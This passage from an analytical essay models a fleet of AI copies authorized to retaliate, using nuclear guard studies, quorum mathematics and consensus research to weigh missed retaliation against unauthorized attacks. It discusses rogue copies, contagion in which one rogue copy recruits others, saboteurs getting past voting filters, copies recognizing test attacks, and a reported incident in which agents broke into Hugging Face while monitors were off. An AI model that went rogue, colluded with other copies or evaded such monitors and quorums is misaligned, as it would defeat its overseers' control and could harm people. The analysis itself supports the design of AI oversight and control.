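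Even mild shirking would matter when each copy is already unlikely to survive. If *s* starts at 0.3 and falls by 5% with each added copy, the chance of retaliation never exceeds 91%. With *A* = *B*, the best number of copies is still 17, but the expected loss rises from 1.9% of *B* to 10.7%. The best number stays the same because each extra copy weakens the others but is also more likely to be needed, and in this example the two effects happen to cancel out.

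Having more guards can also make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. They would be more likely to stay and fight if they had enough colleagues to win. The nearest equivalent for a fleet is for copies to share warnings, which raises *s* as the fleet grows.

Bunn also lists ways that expanding a force in a hurry can make it worse, such as tired guards, shorter training and weaker background checks. Extra copies don't get tired, and they have the same weights as the copies already tested. But an owner in a hurry might put them on poorly secured machines or connect them in untested ways.

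Bunn proposes collecting data from mock attacks on forces of different sizes. A fleet owner could do the same to measure how *s* and *q* change with *n*, which no test of a single copy can show. Bunn warns that guards may not shirk in an exercise, because they know they are being tested. AI copies may also recognize a mock attack.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's hypotheses with a computer simulation. The simulation starts with eight guards at sites that need ten, and administrators keep hiring until they believe security is high enough. The results supported two of the three hypotheses. The policy backfired when there was common-mode failure, meaning that some guards secretly worked for terrorists. Security rose at first, then fell before reaching its target, and administrators responded by hiring more guards. Shirking alone only wasted guards, but it worsened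 the common-mode problem because administrators hired more people to make up for it. Overcompensation did not make the policy backfire by itself, though it left the system more exposed to infiltrators.

These results depend heavily on assumptions that Ghaffarzadegan chose for illustration. In the simulation, no guard's effectiveness falls below 55%, so administrators can always overcome shirking by hiring enough people. The number of guards that managers can supervise is fixed at ten. When the force exceeds that number by 20%, the chance that a given guard is an infiltrator rises twentyfold.

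A similar jump in *q* would greatly increase the risk from a fleet. Suppose an owner can monitor 10 copies properly, each with *q* = 0.001, but adding two more overloads the monitoring and raises *q* to 0.02 for all 12. The chance of an unauthorized act would rise from 1% to 22%. Ghaffarzadegan proposes expanding supervision along with the force, which restored security in the simulation.

The Hugging Face attack supports that advice. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on the evaluations in which the attack began. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

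## Requiring several copies to agree before any acts

A *k*-of-*n* quorum lets the fleet retaliate only when at least *k* of its *n* copies vote to do so. So far *k* has been 1, since any copy could act alone. When *k* is at least 2, a single rogue copy, meaning one that votes to retaliate without authorization, can do no harm by itself, even if nobody notices it. Monitoring protects the fleet only if someone catches the rogue copy in time.

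A quorum fails after an attack if fewer than *k* copies survive, and it fails in peacetime if *k* or more go rogue. When copies are independent, the binomial distribution gives both chances:

P(at least *k* survive) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *s*ⁱ(1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

P(at least *k* go rogue) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *q*ⁱ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Both sums run from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* copies out of *n*. In a fleet of 17, there are 17 ways to choose one copy, 136 ways to choose two and 680 ways to choose three.

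Because *q* is so small, the second sum is close to its first term, which is about C(*n*, *k*)*q*ᵏ. Each extra required vote adds another factor of *q*. For 17 copies, raising the number of required votes from one to two to three lowers the chance of an unauthorized attack from about 17*q* (1.7%) to 136*q*² (0.014%) to 680*q*³ (0.00007%).

### Why the fleet has to grow with the quorum

The last column adds the two risks, which gives the expected loss as a share of *B* when *A* = *B*.

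| Quorum | No retaliation after an attack | Unauthorized attack | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 17 | 0.23% | 1.69% | 1.92% |
| 2 of 17 | 1.93% | 0.0135% | 1.94% |
| 3 of 17 | 7.74% | 0.00007% | 7.74% |
| 2 of 25 | 0.16% | 0.03% | 0.19% |
| 3 of 25 | 0.90% | 0.0002% | 0.90% |
| 2 of 34 | 0.008% | 0.055% | 0.063% |

For an owner who keeps 17 copies, the best number without a quorum, requiring a second vote makes almost no overall difference. It matters only when exactly one copy survives, which has a 1.69% chance, or when exactly one goes rogue, which has a 1.67% chance. In the first case it prevents retaliation, and in the second it stops the rogue copy from acting alone.

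With 25 copies, the chance that exactly one survives an attack is 0.14%, while the chance that exactly one goes rogue is 2.44%. A 2-of-25 quorum therefore has about a tenth of the expected loss of the best fleet without a quorum.

In general, raising the quorum from one to two helps if

*B* · *nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹ > *A* · *ns*(1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻¹

Cancelling *n* turns this into the condition under which the *n*th copy would do more harm than good in a fleet without a quorum. With *A* = *B*, that condition is first met at the eighteenth copy, so an owner who wants more than 17 copies should start requiring two votes.

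The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the choice of *k* in 1988, for systems whose parts can fail in two ways. The same mathematics describes a committee that approves a project when at least *k* members vote for it, and whose members sometimes misjudge both good projects and bad ones. Their condition for the best *k* was indirect and relied on approximations. Two years later Sah found an exact formula, which in the fleet's terms is

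*k*\* = [ln(*B*/*A*) + *n* ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*))] / ln(*s*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *s*))), rounded up

With *A* = *B*, the best quorum is 1 for up to 17 copies, 2 for 18 to 34, and 3 for 35 to 51, rising by one vote for roughly every 17 copies. How bad one failure is relative to the other again matters little. Making an unauthorized attack ten times as bad adds only 0.38 to the quorum before rounding.

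The best quorum is far below a majority. Sah shows that a simple majority is best when the two kinds of failure are equally likely and equally harmful, but here a copy fails to respond to 70% of attacks and goes rogue only 0.1% of the time. A fleet that needed 9 votes out of 17 would retaliate after only 4% of attacks.

*Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error*, which covers both relay circuits and juries, works out when a *k*-of-*n* rule is the best way to combine votes. This rule is always best for identical, independent copies, because only the number of votes helps to tell a real attack from a false alarm. In a fleet of different models, votes from the more reliable models should count for more.

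A quorum also makes deterrence safer. Without one, a fleet needs 7 copies to deter an attacker whose prize is worth ten times the damage from retaliation, and its chance of an unauthorized attack is 0.7%. If two surviving copies must agree to retaliate, the fleet needs 12 copies to deter the same attacker, but the chance of an unauthorized attack falls to 0.007%.

These gains depend heavily on *q*. If the true value is 0.01, ten times the owner's estimate, the 2-of-25 fleet has a 2.6% chance of an unauthorized attack, nearly 90 times what the owner expected. That is still lower than the 15.7% chance for 17 copies without a quorum.

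### Circuits that vote

In lectures at Caltech in January 1952, John von Neumann worked on the related problem of how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. One approach is to do each calculation several times and take a majority vote. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, explained that this is not enough because the parts that count the votes are unreliable too. The machine therefore needs votes on the votes, which leads to a "Who will watch the watchman" problem. Von Neumann found a way around this, but he needed 60,000 parts for each original one to cut a voting component's error rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10²⁰.

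Moore and Shannon worked with relays and used the wiring itself to require agreement. The relays in the earlier example fail to close 10% of the time and close wrongly 5% of the time. Four of them in parallel work properly 81.4% of the time. If an engineer instead wires the four as two parallel pairs in series, current flows only if at least one relay in each pair closes. This circuit fails to close 2.0% of the time, closes wrongly 1.0% of the time and works properly 97.1% of the time.

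Moore and Shannon showed that enough relays, properly arranged, can make a circuit as reliable as desired, however poor the relays are. Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues write in *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* that their method needed between a hundredth and a thousandth of the redundancy that von Neumann's did.

Such a circuit's length *l* is the smallest number of relays that can complete it by closing wrongly, and its width *w* is the smallest number that can break it by staying open. Dăuş and Jianu (2019), in *The shape of the reliability polynomial of a hammock network*, study the brick-patterned circuits that Moore and Shannon proposed. In their formula for the chance that current flows, the lowest power of a relay's chance of closing is *l*. The chance of a false connection therefore falls roughly as *q*ˡ, just as the chance of an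 unauthorized attack falls as *q*ᵏ.

A circuit of width *w* and length *l* needs at least *w* × *l* relays, so protecting against both failures takes many relays. In a 2-of-25 quorum, two rogue copies can start an attack and the loss of 24 copies prevents retaliation, so the length is 2 and the width is 24. A relay circuit with the same margins would need at least 48 relays.

The quorum needs only 25 copies if something counts the votes perfectly, as the binomial formulas assume. If the counter can trigger an attack by mistake with probability *v*, the chance of an unauthorized attack is at least *v*, whatever the quorum. Letting each copy count for itself doesn't solve this, because a copy that can act on its own count can also act on a false one. One rogue copy is then enough to start an attack, as with *k* = 1.

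### What one shared cause does to a quorum

A forged order that deceives every copy satisfies any quorum. If such an event has probability *g*, the chance of an unauthorized attack is at least *g* for every value of *k*. Suppose half of each copy's *q* comes from such events, so that *g* is 0.05%. The chance of an unauthorized attack is then 0.057% with a 2-of-25 quorum and 0.050% with a 3-of-25 quorum. Requiring ten votes would leave it at 0.050%, but the fleet would retaliate after only 19% of attacks.

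Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems for industrial plants have a formula that separates the two parts of this risk. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the rate of false shutdowns for a *k*-of-*n* system, when *k* is at least 2, as approximately

*n* · C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) · [(1 − β)λ]ᵏ · τᵏ⁻¹ + βλ

Here λ is the rate at which each unit gives a false signal, β is the share of false signals with a common cause, and τ is the average time to fix a faulty unit. For a fleet, τ would be the time to find a rogue copy and shut it down.

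The binomial calculation leaves out τ, so its 0.03% for a 2-of-25 quorum counts any two copies that go rogue in the same year, even months apart. If the owner removes each rogue copy within a week on average, and copies are independent, the formula with τ gives only about 0.001% per year. Monitoring and a quorum work well together because the quorum gives the monitors time to act.

The last term, βλ, doesn't depend on *k* or τ. With β at 5%, it adds 0.005% per year, about five times as much as all the independent failures. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that β for false signals may differ from β for failures to respond. Jamming, for instance, can keep a valve from closing when needed but won't make it close by mistake. So an owner who has measured how often copies miss the same attack still doesn't know how often they would accept the same forgery.

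Industrial standards also treat false shutdowns much more lightly than a fleet owner could treat unwarranted retaliation. IEC 61508 classes false shutdowns as safe failures, because a plant that has shut down is normally in a safe state. A quorum designed on that basis would protect mainly against failing to act.

A quorum also reverses one effect of correlation. When any copy can act alone, correlation makes unauthorized attacks rarer. Under a 2-of-25 quorum, correlation instead raises the chance of such an attack, from 0.03% if copies are independent to 0.1% if they always go rogue together. With the quorum, the chance is roughly proportional to *Q*², which curves upward, so by Jensen's inequality any shared variation in *Q* raises the average chance.

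Uncertainty about *q* has the same effect. If there is a 10% chance that *q* is 0.01 and a 90% chance that it is zero, the chance of an unauthorized attack under a 2-of-25 quorum rises from 0.03% to 0.26%. Similarly, majority votes among separately written programs lost much of their value because the programs shared mistakes.

### When one rogue copy recruits a second

Contagion can make a quorum worse than having none. Suppose that once one copy goes rogue, each of the others joins with probability 0.9, as in the earlier contagion model. In a fleet of 25, at least one other copy is then almost certain to join the first. In METR's account, about 58% of the agents on the message board took part in the Hugging Face attack, and a second copy would be almost certain to join at that rate too. The 2-of-25 rule therefore fails if any copy goes rogue, and the chance of that is 2.5%. The owner would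 have been safer with 17 copies and no quorum, where the chance is 1.69%, because the eight extra copies only add more that could go rogue first.

Much weaker contagion still undermines the quorum. If each copy has a 1% chance of joining a rogue copy, the chance of an unauthorized attack under the 2-of-25 rule is 0.55%, about 19 times the figure for independent copies. If the chance of joining is 0.1%, the chance of an attack is 0.09%. The quorum works nearly as well as the binomial formula predicts only if a copy is persuaded to join about as rarely as it goes rogue on its own.

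A larger quorum doesn't help against strong contagion. If each copy joins a rogue one with probability 0.9, the first rogue copy in a fleet of 25 recruits about 22 others on average. An attack leaves only 7.5 copies on average, so the survivors would almost never meet a quorum large enough to block the rogue copies.

Voting could itself spread rogue behaviour if the copies discuss the evidence first, because each would hear from others that may be mistaken or dishonest. The binomial formula applies only if each copy decides before learning how the others voted.

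### Survivors that cannot reach one another

Unlike a copy that can act alone, a quorum needs working links between survivors, and the attack may have cut them. *Connectivity in Probabilistic Graphs* (Jacobs, 1959) models a communication network that loses switching centres and links at random, and studies the chance that every remaining centre can still reach every other. A quorum of two needs less than this, because one pair of survivors that can reach each other is enough.

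If links fail independently, the number of possible pairs protects well against broken links. Suppose each pair of survivors in a 2-of-25 fleet has its own direct link. If each link has a 50% chance of surviving the attack, the chance of no retaliation is 0.9%, compared with 0.16% for perfect links. If each link has only a 10% chance of surviving, the chance of no retaliation rises to 15%. *Reliable Digital Communications Systems Using Unreliable Network Repeater Nodes*, a RAND paper, similarly describes a network that withstands heavy damage with moderate redundancy. It finds that the redundancy needed depends mainly on how much damage the designers expect.

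An attack that takes down the whole network is far more serious, because extra copies can't make up for it. Let *d* be the chance that the survivors are all cut off from one another. With *A* = *B*, a 2-of-25 quorum is better than 17 copies that can each act alone only if *d* is below about 1.7%. A larger fleet with a quorum couldn't tolerate a much higher *d*, because the fleet without a quorum loses only 1.92% of *B*. An enemy that prefers to attack communications could easily push *d* above that limit.

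The limit is much looser for an owner who thinks an attack is unlikely. If *A* is 1% of *B*, the best fleet without a quorum has 4 copies and an expected loss of 0.64% of *B*. A 2-of-21 quorum with perfect links reduces this to 0.026%, and it remains the better choice until *d* reaches about 60%. But a fleet with links that weak would deter few attackers, so using the quorum then makes sense only if an attack would be unlikely anyway.

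### Whether the survivors would agree

Copies that can communicate may still fail to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no preference among the numbers, and each group had up to 50 rounds to exchange proposals and reasons. Even with no saboteurs, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 46.6% for groups of 4 and 33.3% for groups of 16.

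Most failures were stalls, not agreement on a bad number. If a retaliatory fleet stalled after an attack, it would not retaliate. Even with no saboteurs present, mentioning that there might be some reduced the better model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. This is worrying for a fleet, because its copies would need to know that some of the others might be compromised.

The failure rates probably don't apply to a quorum vote. Berdoz and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, small models far behind today's best, and the larger one succeeded about four times as often as the smaller. Their task was also harder, since every agent had to choose the same number out of 51, while a 2-of-25 quorum needs only two copies to answer yes to one question. Still, with *A* = *B*, failing to agree even 2% of the time would cancel the quorum's advantage.

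Counting by a fixed rule may work better than discussion. A classical theorem states that a group of agents that can all communicate has a method guaranteed to reach agreement only if fewer than a third of them are saboteurs. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested a small Llama model well inside that limit, with 15 honest agents and two saboteurs. The honest agents agreed in between none and eight of ten runs, depending on how random the model's choices were. When Anand and Pappas added a filter that discarded the two highest and two lowest proposals before each agent chose, the honest agents agreed in every run. The filter also worked when it discarded more proposals than there were saboteurs, so an owner would not need to know the exact number. But the saboteurs always pushed towards extreme numbers, which the filter removes, and Anand and Pappas note that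 a subtler saboteur could get past it.

If all the surviving copies had to reach the same decision, the theorem would require at least four survivors to guarantee agreement despite one saboteur. A fleet of 25 would have fewer than four survivors after 3.3% of attacks, and it would take 37 copies to bring that below the 0.16% failure rate of the simple 2-of-25 rule. The survivors' network would also have to stay connected after the loss of any two copies. Simply counting votes avoids these requirements and gives a rogue copy less opportunity to persuade the others.
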